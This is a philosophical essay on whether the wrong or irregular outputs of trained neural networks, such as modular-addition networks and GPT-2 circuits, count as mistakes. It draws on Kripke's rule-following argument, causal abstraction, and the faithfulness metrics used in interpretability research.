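Even in biology, an idealized drawing doesn't by itself set a standard of correctness. Real hearts have less regular outlines than the textbook heart and no blue half, and no doctor treats those differences as disease. Doctors do say that a heart malfunctions when it departs from the textbook heart in certain other ways, but picking out those departures requires knowing what hearts are for, and the drawing doesn't settle that by being idealized.

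The word "approximate" can obscure this gap. In Norton's usage, only descriptions approximate, so the cosine approximates the network. Researchers often write instead that the network approximates the cosine, which makes the cosine look like the network's target, even though closeness is symmetric.

### What "noise" can mean

"Noise" is also ambiguous, with at least three meanings in this field. It can mean *unexplained variance*, the part of the numbers that a formula doesn't reproduce. It can mean a *disturbance*, the effect of a separate cause that interferes with the process under study, like crackle on a telephone line. Or it can mean a *failure*, something in the network that keeps it from doing what it should, and that counts as a mistake if it reaches the output.

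Unexplained variance depends on the formula. The pizza formula, for instance, leaves out the weaker waves at twice each key frequency. Yip and colleagues worked out what such a wave would add to the logits if it acted alone:

−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), times a constant.

When the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the clock, the first cosine is close to −1, so the whole expression favours the right answer just where the pizza formula is weak. When the inputs are equal, the extra wave works against the right answer, but the main wave is strongest there. A researcher who dismissed the weaker wave as noise would have missed a part that makes the network more reliable. Yip and colleagues instead called their own first analysis "importantly incomplete".

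Showing that something is a disturbance requires evidence of two causes. The finished addition network has no random element, so the same question always produces the same numbers. There is some evidence, however, that two processes overlapped during training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training questions. This loss fell while the network was memorising and rose as the clocks took over, which suggests that the network had two ways of producing its answers. It doesn't show which was interfering with the other. At epoch 1,400, the memorised material was producing the right answers to the training questions, and the clocks were not yet in use.

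Nanda and colleagues move from describing unexplained variance to describing failure without marking the steps. They report their measurements in neutral terms, such as "variance explained" and "residual". The experiments that replace parts of the network with formulas come under the heading "Correctness checks", which refers to the correctness of the description. But they report that replacement "does not harm and sometimes even improves model performance". Performance here means low loss on questions labelled by addition, so "improves" compares the network with the task function. They call the period in which the memorised material shrinks the "cleanup" phase. In the caption to a graph of accuracy with only the key frequencies left in place, they conclude that the network learns to "generalize modulo deleting noise before it removes the noise", where "modulo" means "apart from".

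In that caption, "noise" means every wave outside the five key frequencies, so it is defined by what the formula leaves out. The word "removes" implies that these waves are a disturbance. The graph measures accuracy at addition, so the noise interferes with the network's success at the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark equate noise with error directly, since the "noise" they left out was GPT-J's wrong sums.

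Nanda and colleagues had reasons for using the word "cleanup". They had trained the network to add, and they could point to a cause of the cleanup in weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply in the same period. But weight decay acts on the weights that do the addition as well as on those that store memorised answers, so it can't by itself show that only the first belong to the computation. A part left out of the description isn't necessarily harmful, either. Removing the waves outside the key frequencies lowered the finished network's loss by 70%, but removing the path around the neurons, which the description also omits, nearly quadrupled it.

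## Kripke's argument that idealizing a machine presupposes its function

Anyone who calls a network's output a mistake assumes that the network has a function it can fail to perform, whereas chemists assume no such thing about carbon dioxide. Kripke argued that we make this assumption about every calculating machine, and that nothing in the machine itself justifies the assumption. His argument grew out of an objection to a theory about people, and many of the replies are also about people.

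### Someone who always forgets to carry

The theory, *dispositionalism*, holds in its simplest form that a person means addition by "plus" if the person is disposed to answer questions of the form *x* + *y* with the sum. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains that the theory is attractive because dispositions, unlike past answers, also cover questions that nobody has asked yet, so they seem able to determine the right answer to a new question.

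Simple dispositionalism has trouble with someone like Smith, who forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Smith also answers 115 to 68 + 57, writing down the 5 of 15 and dropping the 1. These answers always match a function that one could call *no-carry addition*, which agrees with ordinary addition whenever the last digits add up to 9 or less, as they do in 5,500 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The *error problem* is that, according to simple dispositionalism, Smith means this function by "plus" and none of the answers is a mistake.

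The error problem also arises outside arithmetic. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) imagines someone who is disposed to call a horsey-looking cow a "horse" on a dark night. If the word means whatever the person is disposed to apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and the person was right about the cow. A theory that equates correct use with actual use therefore rules out error by definition. Kripke also objects that people have no dispositions towards numbers too long to read, but the error problem arises for small sums too.

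### Removing the faults

A dispositionalist can reply that the only answers that count are those Smith would give under ideal conditions, when rested, sober, undistracted and equipped with a perfect memory. Smith would then presumably carry the 1 and answer 38.

Kripke agrees that someone who means addition would give the sum under ideal conditions, but he thinks this is true only because of what the person means. Under the same conditions, someone who meant quus would answer 5 to 68 + 57. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) quotes Kripke as writing that the claim about ideal conditions "presupposes a prior notion of my having an intention to mean one function" rather than another. The dispositionalist therefore can't use that claim to establish which function the person means.

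Smith illustrates the circle, because one has to know what Smith means before deciding which habits are faults. If Smith means addition, forgetting to carry the 1 is a fault that ideal conditions remove. The fault would instead be any habit of carrying left over from school if Smith means no-carry addition.

Boghossian uses Kripke's charge to specify what a better dispositionalist theory would need. It must find a property, M, that all dispositions to use a word correctly have and no others do, and define M without mentioning meaning or intention. "Answers given after eight hours' sleep" is an admissible candidate, though probably a bad one. "Answers given when Smith is adding properly" would pick out the right answers, but it is inadmissible because it already contains the word "adding". Boghossian also requires that having M amount to being correct in a sense that motivates people, but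 that requirement belongs to the dispute over whether meaning is prescriptive.

### Machines that break down

One of the candidate facts in Kripke's book is a machine that embodies addition. He promised in a footnote to say more about machines, and did so in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from a transcript of the lecture Kripke gave in Austria. In that lecture, Kripke argued on his own behalf rather than Wittgenstein's, and his target was functionalism, chiefly the version that compares the mind to software running on the brain. A mechanical adder carries the one by turning a gear, and an electronic adder does it by sending a pulse. "Carrying the one" is a functional description that covers both. A researcher who writes that a network adds two angles is also giving a functional description.

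Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, observes that Kripke attacked functionalism at what many consider its strongest point, the claim that a physical computer embodies an abstract program. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physical machines break down and malfunction, so they realize abstract programs only imperfectly.
2. Whether a given event is a breakdown depends on which function the machine computes.
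3. One can tell which function the machine computes only after idealizing its behaviour, which means setting its breakdowns aside.
4. So one must already know the function in order to idealize, and must already have idealized in order to know the function.

The first premise is the least controversial. A particular machine might happen to work flawlessly until someone scraps it, but even that record wouldn't identify its function. Burgess imagines "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If the limit exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe, no machine will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ.

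Kripke supports the second premise by claiming that "malfunctioning" is a relational term, more like "to the left of" than "hot". A machine malfunctions only relative to a program one considers it to be running, so the same machine may malfunction as a multiplier but work perfectly as a nultiplier. Burgess grants that malfunctioning relative to a given program is arguably a physical property, but this doesn't help until something determines which program is relevant. People rarely notice this gap because the machines they use have designers who had a program in mind. Kripke asks about a machine that fell from the sky and so has no designer.

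Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, illustrates the argument with an adding machine. When one of its gears sticks, we say the machine has stopped adding properly. But relative to an eccentric program, the stuck gear is working correctly, and a gear that turned freely would be malfunctioning. A reader of Feser's post gave a less eccentric example, a pocket calculator that shows "Error" for sums above a certain size. It could be failing to add large numbers, or correctly computing a function whose value for large numbers is "Error". The reader also mentioned fuses, which people design to burn out.

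### Opening the machine

Other readers of Feser's post objected that anyone who understands circuits can open the machine and see whether it adds or quadds. To compute quus in the ordinary way, a machine needs a part that checks whether either input is 57 or more. An engineer who finds no such part can predict that the machine will output 125 for 68 + 57, even if nobody has ever entered that sum. Inspection is therefore enough to answer a skeptic who wonders only what the machine will do next.

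A machine's physical makeup does not settle what counts as a breakdown. The adding circuit in a 32-bit processor handles whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that number gives 0. Someone counting money would call this an error, while someone who wanted arithmetic modulo 4,294,967,296 would call it correct, even if they agreed about every wire and voltage in the circuit. This is a better example than Kripke's invented function "quus" because programmers actually use the same circuit in both ways.

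Even the code for reading the voltages is open to choice. Take a gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. It computes "or" if high stands for 1, but "and" if high stands for 0. Burgess mentions that, for this reason, malfunctioning is strictly a relation between a physical object, a program, and a way of construing the object as running the program.

In *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics*, Buechner (2018) considers the objection that a machine undergoes only one physical process, so it can't be computing two functions at once. He replies that this process doesn't determine whether the machine is working normally as a computer of *F* and breaking down as a computer of *G*, or the reverse. He also considers the objection that a diagnostic tool could decide the matter. But such a tool compares readings with a specification, so two technicians,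 one with the specification for an ordinary adder and the other with the specification for a clock adder, would get different verdicts on the same circuit.

### A wire that counts pulses

A more direct reply to Kripke is that one can idealize a machine without naming its function. Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) argues that the usual account of physical computation needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration" to avoid the circularity. Ramos-Díaz's *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (2026) describes Stabler's example of a wire that receives a number of voltage pulses at one end and delivers the same number at the other. If *n* pulses stand for the number *n*, the wire computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged. The laws of physics guarantee this result for any number of pulses if the wire operates normally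 and nothing interferes.

Ramos-Díaz then supposes that the wire delivers nothing if it receives more than ten pulses. Stabler would say that it computes identity but malfunctions, or reaches its limit, above ten. Ramos-Díaz offers an alternative rule, *quidentity*, which returns *n* for small numbers and 0 for larger ones. (His formula switches to 0 at ten rather than eleven, so strictly the wire would give one wrong output, at exactly ten pulses.) He imagines moving the wire, undamaged, to a distant planet where people use quidentity every day and judge the wire an excellent quidentity device. Physics explains why the eleventh pulse stops the output, but not whether this is a failure.

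Stabler has a good answer to part of this. Suppose the wire stops conducting because eleven pulses overheat it. One can then define normal operation as a temperature below 80 degrees, without mentioning the identity function. It is also a physical fact that the wire would deliver eleven pulses if something kept it below 80 degrees. Feser, following Buechner, says that any claim about what a machine would have done without its malfunction presupposes a program. That is true if the claim uses the word "malfunction", but the claim about the wire specifies a temperature instead. The third premise is therefore too strong as a claim about what one can *state*.

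The people on the other planet can likewise define normal operation without mentioning quidentity, as running the wire without artificial cooling. Under their conditions, the wire delivers nothing for eleven pulses. Both definitions are purely physical, and both claims about the wire are true. Stabler still needs a reason to treat 80 degrees as the limit of normal operation. The obvious reason is that the wire stops returning the right number above that temperature, but this assumes that the wire is supposed to compute identity.

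Ramos-Díaz argues that if physical facts can't exclude either rule, a purely physical device would have to follow both at once, which is impossible, so no device follows a mathematical rule through its physical properties alone. He infers that human reasoning must go beyond the physical. A physicalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the wire follows neither infinite rule. It implements a finite table, with an output for each number of pulses that anyone could feed into it, and the physical facts determine that table completely. But then no output can count as a mistake, because the table only records what the wire does.

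### Ideal gases and fast tortoises

Kripke doubted that anyone could know what people would say if they had enough extra brain matter to add enormous numbers, and suggested leaving such speculation to "science fiction writers and futurologists". According to Boghossian, Jerry Fodor replied that nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules really met the conditions of the ideal gas law, but we still know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure. Scientists can therefore accept a law about ideal conditions without knowing everything else that would happen under them.

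Boghossian thinks this disposes of Kripke's doubt, but not that it proves the dispositionalist right. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, yet nobody would say that actual tortoises can overtake hares. Only some idealizations are permissible, and philosophers have no systematic account of which. Boghossian leaves it to Kripke to show that the dispositionalist's idealizations are the wrong kind. This seems fair for the question about larger brains, but less fair in Smith's case, because there the dispositionalist proposes a specific idealization, removing forgetfulness, and Kripke has said what is wrong with it.

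Fodor's comparison with gases also suggests a physical basis for idealizing a machine. Real gases follow the ideal gas law more closely as their pressure falls, whatever anyone wants from them. Similarly, a machine's outputs might come closer to the correct sums as we cool it, protect it from knocks and steady its power supply. If so, we could idealize it as an adder without first believing that it adds.

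But a machine may show other trends. If one heats a calculator until its display goes blank for every question, its behaviour also approaches a simple limit, in which it never answers, but nobody thinks this is what the calculator really computes. To prefer the first trend, one needs a reason for calling the cooler machine more normal. Chemists don't face this choice, because they use different laws for different conditions and never have to say that a gas under high pressure is behaving incorrectly. Fodor's reply therefore defends idealization as a way of describing what systems do, but it doesn't explain why a departure from the ideal counts as a mistake.

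### Normal situations and stable answers

The philosopher Jared Warren published the most detailed recent attempt at an explanation in 2020. He proposes three conditions on the dispositions that fix what a person means by "plus". The situations in which the person answers must be *normal*, meaning that nothing inside or outside the person interferes with their general cognitive functioning. This excludes drunkenness, exhaustion and mind-altering chemicals in the air. The disposition must be *general*, meaning that the person gives the same answer in the overwhelming majority of those situations. It must also be *stable*, meaning that the proportion of other answers tends to zero as the number of attempts grows.

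None of these conditions contains the word "addition", and together they allow for mistakes. If Jones once forgets to carry in the seventeenth step of a long sum, this is an error because Jones would carry at that step in nearly all normal situations. On the simple theory, the slip would instead be part of what Jones meant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in November 2026, objects that Jones could meet all three conditions while meaning addition and answering correctly, or while meaning a quus-like function and answering incorrectly every time. There are infinitely many such functions, and according to the entry it is hard to see how a definition of "normal" could exclude them all without a clause to the effect that Jones means addition.

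Warren replies that meaning addition consists in having the disposition, which is not merely evidence for some further state. If he is right, nobody could have the disposition and mean quus, just as nothing could be H₂O without being water. Insisting that someone could assumes that his theory is false. The objection does show, however, that Warren needs an argument for his definition, since listing the conditions doesn't by itself explain why they should fix a standard.

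Berg tests the conditions one by one. He asks why oxygen doesn't count as interfering with people, since they answer differently with and without it. Warren could reply that human cognition evolved in air that contained oxygen. Berg is unsure how persuasive this reply is but doesn't pursue it. His more ingenious objection, to the stability condition, uses *temporal quaddition*, which follows quus on prime-numbered attempts and addition on all the others. Suppose Jones answers 125 to 68 + 57 every time. His answers conflict with temporal quaddition on 25 of the first 100 attempts, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million. The share of conflicting answers keeps falling towards zero, so by Warren's definition Jones is stably disposed to follow temporal quaddition too.

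Requiring a faster fall wouldn't help, because the skeptic could replace the primes with powers of two, of which there are only 20 in the first million. But Warren could require that the function depend only on the two numbers in the question and not on how often someone has asked it. This would exclude temporal quaddition without naming addition, so he can probably repair the stability condition.

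Systematic mistakes are harder for Warren to handle. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, even when sober, rested and in fresh air. Smith's answers are normal, general and stable, so Warren must conclude that 28 is correct. He can avoid this by counting the forgetfulness as an internal factor that interferes with Smith's thinking. But it interferes only if Smith is trying to add, because if Smith means no-carry addition, the habit is part of the procedure. Berg makes a similar point with a person who calls both elms and beeches "elms" while agreeing that they are different kinds of tree. Warren's conditions imply that this person means "elm or beech" by "elm", which the person would deny.

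Some people like Smith may really mean something else by "plus", depending on what else they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each meaning to a single disposition, and that a theory which considers all of a person's dispositions together can survive. If Smith counts two piles of 19 marbles, gets 38 and then crosses out the 28, that is a reason to call 28 a mistake by Smith's own standards, but there is no such reason if Smith keeps the 28 and decides something is wrong with the marbles. Considering all the dispositions together therefore helps with the more ordinary cases, but it still requires a way to decide which dispositions prevail when they conflict, and choosing the ones that agree with addition would be circular.

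### What makes a condition normal

Guardo calls this difficulty the *privilege argument* and separates it from the error problem, which is that a theory gives the wrong verdict on cases like Smith's. The privilege argument applies even to a theory that gets every verdict right. People have some dispositions when rested and others when drunk, and anyone who lets only the first kind fix meaning has to explain why, without saying that the rested dispositions are the ones that produce correct answers. The same demand applies to Stabler's wire, because its behaviour below 80 degrees and its behaviour when it overheats are equally physical.

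Defining normal conditions as the usual ones avoids circularity, but it fails for persistent faults, because a calculator's permanently stuck gear would then count as normal. Warren's appeal to evolution does better because it gives a reason for treating air with oxygen as normal that doesn't depend on arithmetic. Feser reports Buechner's objection to evolutionary answers in general, which is that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. The objection is sound for programs that differ only on questions nobody ever faced, but it doesn't affect Warren's narrower claim about oxygen. A more serious limitation is that human cognition evolved long before written arithmetic, so the conditions that kept our ancestors' brains working needn't be the ones that set the standard for it.

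In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends Kripke's argument beyond theories of mind to the textbook definition of a computer as a physical machine for performing physical computations. At each step of a process, the machine may be working normally or breaking down relative to a given function. Even with only these two possibilities, the number of pathways doubles at every step, reaching 1,024 after ten. Buechner distinguishes weak skepticism, which leaves some source of evidence open, from strong skepticism, which leaves none, and denies that Kripke's argument is merely weak. He holds that users have to stipulate what their machine computes, but leaves open which users are entitled to do so.

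His warning that we may never know just what computers are goes further than the argument requires. Engineers can determine whether a machine works as an adder and, separately, whether it works as a clock adder, and both are ordinary physical findings. They can also define computing so that a machine computes a function relative to a code and a set of operating conditions. But they can't justifiably say, on physical grounds alone, that the machine is a malfunctioning adder rather than something else working correctly.

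Stabler and Warren have shown that one can state normal conditions without naming a function, which is more than Kripke's argument allows. Neither has found a reason for choosing one set of conditions over another that would convince someone who didn't already have a view about what the machine or person was computing. There may be no such reason, but Kripke hasn't proved this. He showed only that the obvious ways of defining "normal" are circular.

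## The argument applied to trained networks

Kripke's argument starts from the fact that machines break down, but a trained network's wrong answers usually have a different cause. When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, the computer running it is normally working properly. It multiplies and adds exactly as the weights specify, and this produces the wrong answer. Apart from tiny differences in rounding, any other computer with the same weights would give that answer too.

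### Wrong answers without breakdowns

Hardware faults sometimes make a computer depart from a network's weights. If stray radiation flips a bit in memory, for example, engineers can detect the change by comparing the memory with the saved file. But such faults explain almost none of the errors that interpretability researchers study, so for networks the argument has to start from cases where the weights themselves produce outputs that differ from those of the described function.

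Kripke also held that one can tell which function a machine computes only after setting its breakdowns aside. This is false of the addition network's implemented function, because the table of its 12,769 outputs is complete and exact. Nobody could make such a table for a person. With a network, idealization begins only when a researcher moves from the table to a described function that differs from it. The argument then runs as follows:

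1. The weights of some networks produce outputs that differ from the described function.
2. Whether such an output is a mistake depends on whether the network computes the described function or the implemented one.
3. The outputs alone favour the implemented function, because it matches all of them.
4. So anyone who holds that the network computes the described function and makes mistakes must either cite something besides its outputs or assume the described function from the start.

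This conclusion is weaker than Kripke's, since it leaves open that something besides the outputs could settle the matter.

Nobody appears to have published this argument about circuit descriptions. The closest work is by Barman and colleagues, who apply Kripke's skeptical argument to how networks behave on new inputs. They trained language models to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76% of sums right within that range but none with 21 or 22 digits. When the researchers gave it extra information about which digits line up, it scored 92% within the range, 73% just beyond it and 34% at 23 or 24 digits.

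Barman and colleagues distinguish competence, which is having the rule, from performance, which is carrying it out with limited memory and precision. They expect a model that has the rule to get gradually worse as numbers get longer, so they interpret a sudden collapse as a sign that the model never learned it. But a 32-bit adding circuit also fails suddenly, as soon as a sum no longer fits in 32 bits, and engineers attribute this to limited storage, which is a performance problem. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks the rule or only the memory or precision to carry it out.

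### Twenty wrong answers

Suppose a network like the addition network answers all but 20 of the 12,769 questions correctly. For 68 + 57, it always gives 109 instead of 12.

The skeptic can now pose a dilemma. If the network computes its implemented function, it can't make mistakes, because that function gives 109 for 68 and 57. If it computes addition, something beyond its input-output behaviour must make the 20 answers mistakes. As outputs, they are no different from the other 12,749, because the same weights produce both just as reliably.

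Philosophical theories of computation tend to support the view that the network computes only its implemented function. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* holds that a physical system implements a computational model only if the model describes it accurately. An idealized model may be useful, but the system "does not literally realize the model". Rescorla requires that the system "reliably conforms" to the model's instructions. This does not allow for a few exceptions, because he explains it as a claim about what the system would do in each state with each input. The toy network does not meet this requirement for addition, since given 68 and 57 it would reliably do something other than add.

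Chalmers (1996) sets an equally strict standard in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that even a rock implements every program of a certain simple kind if its successive states are labeled suitably. Chalmers replies that to implement a program, a system must match every step in the program's specification, including steps that never come up in practice. By this standard, a network that gets 20 entries in the addition table wrong does not fully implement addition.

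One can call the toy network an adder in a looser sense without contradicting these theories. But anyone who does so and also calls the 20 answers mistakes still has to explain what makes them wrong.

### An adder with something added

One possible explanation is that the network contains a mechanism for adding and something else interferes with it. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares this to a child's written working. If the working follows the right method but contains a few errors, a teacher still concludes that the child can multiply. The post suggests that mechanistic analysis could provide similar evidence about a network.

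Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, provides a philosophical basis for this reply. A network that correctly labels pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, an indeterminacy for which Budding cites Kripke. Budding contrasts conformity with *tacit knowledge*, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, which requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. An example from Chalmers shows why internal structure matters. One machine outputs 0 for every input, while another works out whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The two machines seem to perform different computations, even though their outputs are identical.

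Suppose the toy network has five working clocks and also a few neurons that respond only to the 20 pairs, each time raising the score of a wrong answer. For 68 + 57, the clocks give 12 the highest score, but the extra neurons push a wrong answer above it. If a researcher removes these neurons, the network adds correctly on every question. This would be a real discovery about the network and a good reason to say that it contains an adder, whereas a plain lookup table with the same outputs would not contain one.

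Finding that the extra neurons are separable from the rest of the toy network would not show that either part is a fault. A calendar program may count every year divisible by 4 as a leap year and use a separate line of code to exclude century years not divisible by 400. Deleting that line leaves a simpler program that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Similarly, an engineer who wanted addition with 20 exceptions might build the toy network exactly as it is.

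The errors might come from the same neurons that produce the right answers elsewhere, rather than from a separate part. This would happen if small inaccuracies in those neurons happened to add up on those 20 pairs.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a mixture of these situations in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Katie and Vanessa went to the shop, and Vanessa gave a bone to", where the label is the name that appears only once, here Katie. It preferred the other name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. Earlier researchers had attributed the model's ability to do this task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the circuit made the same choice as the full model for 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong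 ones. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the wrong answers. A gap remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers that the model had preferred by similar margins, so close calls alone don't explain the difference.

At first this looks like an adder with something added. There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit fails to reproduce a wrong answer, it gives the right one. Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted heads at 63 selected positions. On a new set of sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors instead of 14%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

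But the restored heads act through the original circuit. That circuit has heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name, and the restored heads change the signals these heads send. For 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, passing the changed signals to the original circuit was enough to make it choose the wrong name, so these errors pass through the same heads that produce the right answers.

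Restoring the heads can also help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing outputs with those from a different sentence instead of averages, restoring the heads raised agreement on right answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. The researcher's choice of replacement therefore partly determines whether these heads look like a disturbance or a useful part of the mechanism.

### Two descriptions of one network

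Another reply is that nobody has to choose between the two functions. Chalmers points out that a physical system usually implements several computations at once. Which ones it implements is an objective matter, although our choice of description may depend on our purposes. Perhaps the toy network computes its implemented function exactly and addition approximately.

The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, the detailed system *L* might be the network and the simpler system *H* the steps in a circuit description. A map τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a map ω translates interventions, meaning changes that a researcher makes to *L*, into changes to *H*. The description is an exact abstraction if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

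τ(run(*L*, *i*)) = run(*H*, ω(*i*)).

In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and running the description. For example, a researcher could give the network 68 + 57 but replace its internal position for 68 with the one for 70. If the network adds angles, it should then output 14.

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so 20 wrong answers are enough to rule it out for addition. *Approximate causal abstraction* replaces the equation with a score:

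*S* over *i* ~ *P* of Sim(τ(run(*L*, *i*)), run(*H*, ω(*i*))).

Here Sim compares the two outcomes, *P* is a probability distribution over the interventions, and *S* is a statistic, such as the average, that turns the comparisons into one number. If this number passes a chosen cutoff, η, the description counts as an η-approximate abstraction.

Geiger and colleagues describe ordinary addition, as an example, by a system that handles only multiples of ten. For 19 + 19, rounding the true sum down to a multiple of ten gives 30, but rounding each number down before adding gives 20. The gap is 10 when the last digits add to 10 or more, which happens in 45% of cases, and 0 otherwise, so the average gap is 4.5. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives an earlier definition that uses the largest gap, which here is 10.

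The same choice matters for the toy network. If matching outputs score 1, different outputs score 0, and every question is equally likely, addition averages 12,749/12,769, or 99.84%. If only the worst case counts, addition scores 0, as it would for a network that never gave a right answer. It also averages 0 if *P* covers only the 20 exceptional questions.

None of these choices requires the researcher to assume that the network is supposed to add, so the definition avoids Kripke's circle. But the score doesn't single out addition, because more than 10^104 functions differ from the implemented function on exactly 20 questions, and they all score 99.84%. Interventions on the network's internal steps would rule out many of them. Researchers could also prefer addition because it is simple, but then they would have to ask how many bits it takes to list its exceptions.

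Both descriptions of the toy network can therefore be true, one exactly and the other approximately, so they don't conflict. But this doesn't make 109 a mistake. Beckers and colleagues illustrate approximate abstraction with a climate model that reduces detailed wind and sea-temperature measurements to a few states, such as El Niño. When the model predicts poorly, the error is in the model rather than the ocean, as with the gas law.

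Rescorla's distinction between two uses of computational models helps explain why networks seem different from oceans. Computer scientists mainly use a model as a blueprint, and if the machine doesn't match it, they can fix the machine. Psychologists mainly use a model as a hypothesis about an existing creature, and if the creature doesn't match it, they revise the model. For the toy network, addition was the designers' blueprint when they labelled the training data, and it is the researchers' hypothesis when they study the trained network. A mismatch with addition counts as a mistake by the network only when addition is used as a blueprint. A good approximation score supports the hypothesis but doesn't make it a blueprint. Whether the designers' aims can set a standard for the network is a separate question.

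### Departures without mistakes

Researchers can also describe the 20 answers without calling them mistakes. English speakers usually form the past tense by adding "-ed", and "went" departs from that pattern but is correct. A researcher could likewise report that the toy network follows addition on 12,749 questions and departs from it on 20.

This means accepting that the network makes no mistakes by any standard of its own. That would be hard to accept in Kripke's original case, because people such as Smith may cross out their own answers, and a theory that counts those answers as correct misdescribes the people who gave them. The toy network never checks or withdraws an answer, so there is no similar evidence against the claim. The claim is harder to accept for large language models, which sometimes correct a sum partway through an answer.

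The skeptic can object that "departure" is also relative. Compared with a function that matches the network only on the 20 questions, the other 12,749 answers are the departures. This is true, but it does little to weaken the argument, because calling something a departure doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong. Two researchers can compare the same network with different patterns without contradicting each other. They need a reason to find one pattern more useful than another, but they don't need to think the network ought to follow it.

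This is enough for most circuit research, because the researcher can still explain how the network produces its outputs and predict the effects of changing a part. The main drawback concerns vocabulary, since a researcher who uses words such as "error" and "cleanup" should specify whose standard they refer to.

### Inexact steps and right answers

The dilemma doesn't arise for the real addition network, which implements addition modulo 113. The skeptic can't appeal to untested inputs, because there are none, and a complete table of inputs and outputs fits only one function.

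The skeptic could still dispute what the symbols stand for. If each symbol stood for a number one greater than it usually does, the same table would give *x* + *y* − 1. But this doubt is about the encoding, and would remain even if every step inside the network were exact.

An inexact network can have an exact description. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that receives two pairs of binary digits and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the digits match in both pairs or in neither. The network adds 1 if exactly one pair is mismatched, then subtracts 0.99 for each mismatched pair (the last two weights must be negative for the example to work). Finally, it replaces any negative total with 0. One mismatch gives 0.01, while none or two give 0. Idealization in this network concerns only how it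 reaches its answers, and even there a circuit of three logic gates describes it exactly if one reads 0 as "yes" and any positive number as "no". The description is exact, although 0.01 is far from the 1 that an engineer might have used, because it distinguishes only between zero and positive numbers.

The last step of the addition network is similar, because the answer depends only on which logit is highest. But a description in terms of cosines assigns a definite number to each intermediate step, and the network's numbers are slightly different.

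Saying that these numbers are close to cosines doesn't presuppose any right answers. The comparison is between two sets of numbers and doesn't use the training labels. The skeptic may prefer to say that the network perfectly computes its own slightly irregular waves, and the researcher can agree, since both statements are true.

The researcher and the skeptic disagree only if the researcher adds that the irregularities are mistakes. The skeptic's argument then applies in full, and it is harder to answer than it is for wrong outputs, because the designers specified which answers they wanted but not that the network should use cosines. An irregular wave could count as a defect because it brings a wrong answer closer to being chosen, but that judgment would rely on the standard for the answers.

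## Whether tests of a circuit already use the right answers

Researchers can compare a network's numbers with cosines without knowing any right answers, but they usually also run *ablations*, removing a part of the network or replacing it with the description's formula and then scoring the outputs. Some scores compare these outputs with the task's labels, and others compare them with the unaltered network's outputs. Only the second kind measures *faithfulness*, which is how closely a description matches the network rather than the task.

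### Scoring against labels or against the network

Accuracy and loss are label-based. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the labelled answer has the highest logit, and loss also depends on how much probability that answer gets. Variance explained is label-free, because it compares the network's numbers with a formula's. So is agreement, the share of questions on which the altered and unaltered networks give the same answer. A third label-free measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities of all the answers. If the unaltered network gives answer *c* the probability *p*(*c*) and the altered one gives it *q*(*c*), the divergence is

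Σ *p*(*c*) ln(*p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*)), summed over all answers *c*.

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero for an answer that *p* favours.

This formula reduces to the loss when *p* puts all its probability on the labelled answer, because the only remaining term is −ln *q*(label). A researcher can therefore run the test without labels by using the network's own probabilities instead.

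The substitution can reverse the result. Suppose the damaged copy of the addition network, given 68 + 57, assigns a probability of 0.9 to 20 and 0.1 to the right answer, 12. A circuit description with perfect angles might assign 0.99 to 12 and 0.01 to 20. Replacing the network with the description lowers the loss on this question from 2.30 to 0.01, so the description scores well by loss. But its divergence from the network's output is 3.82, which is very poor.

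The finished addition network answers every problem correctly, so a replacement's accuracy always equals its agreement with the network. Testing accuracy therefore presupposes nothing about what the network should do, even if the researcher computes it from the labels. Loss is different, because it reaches zero only when the right answer gets a probability of exactly 1, which the network never gives.

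### What the ablations measured

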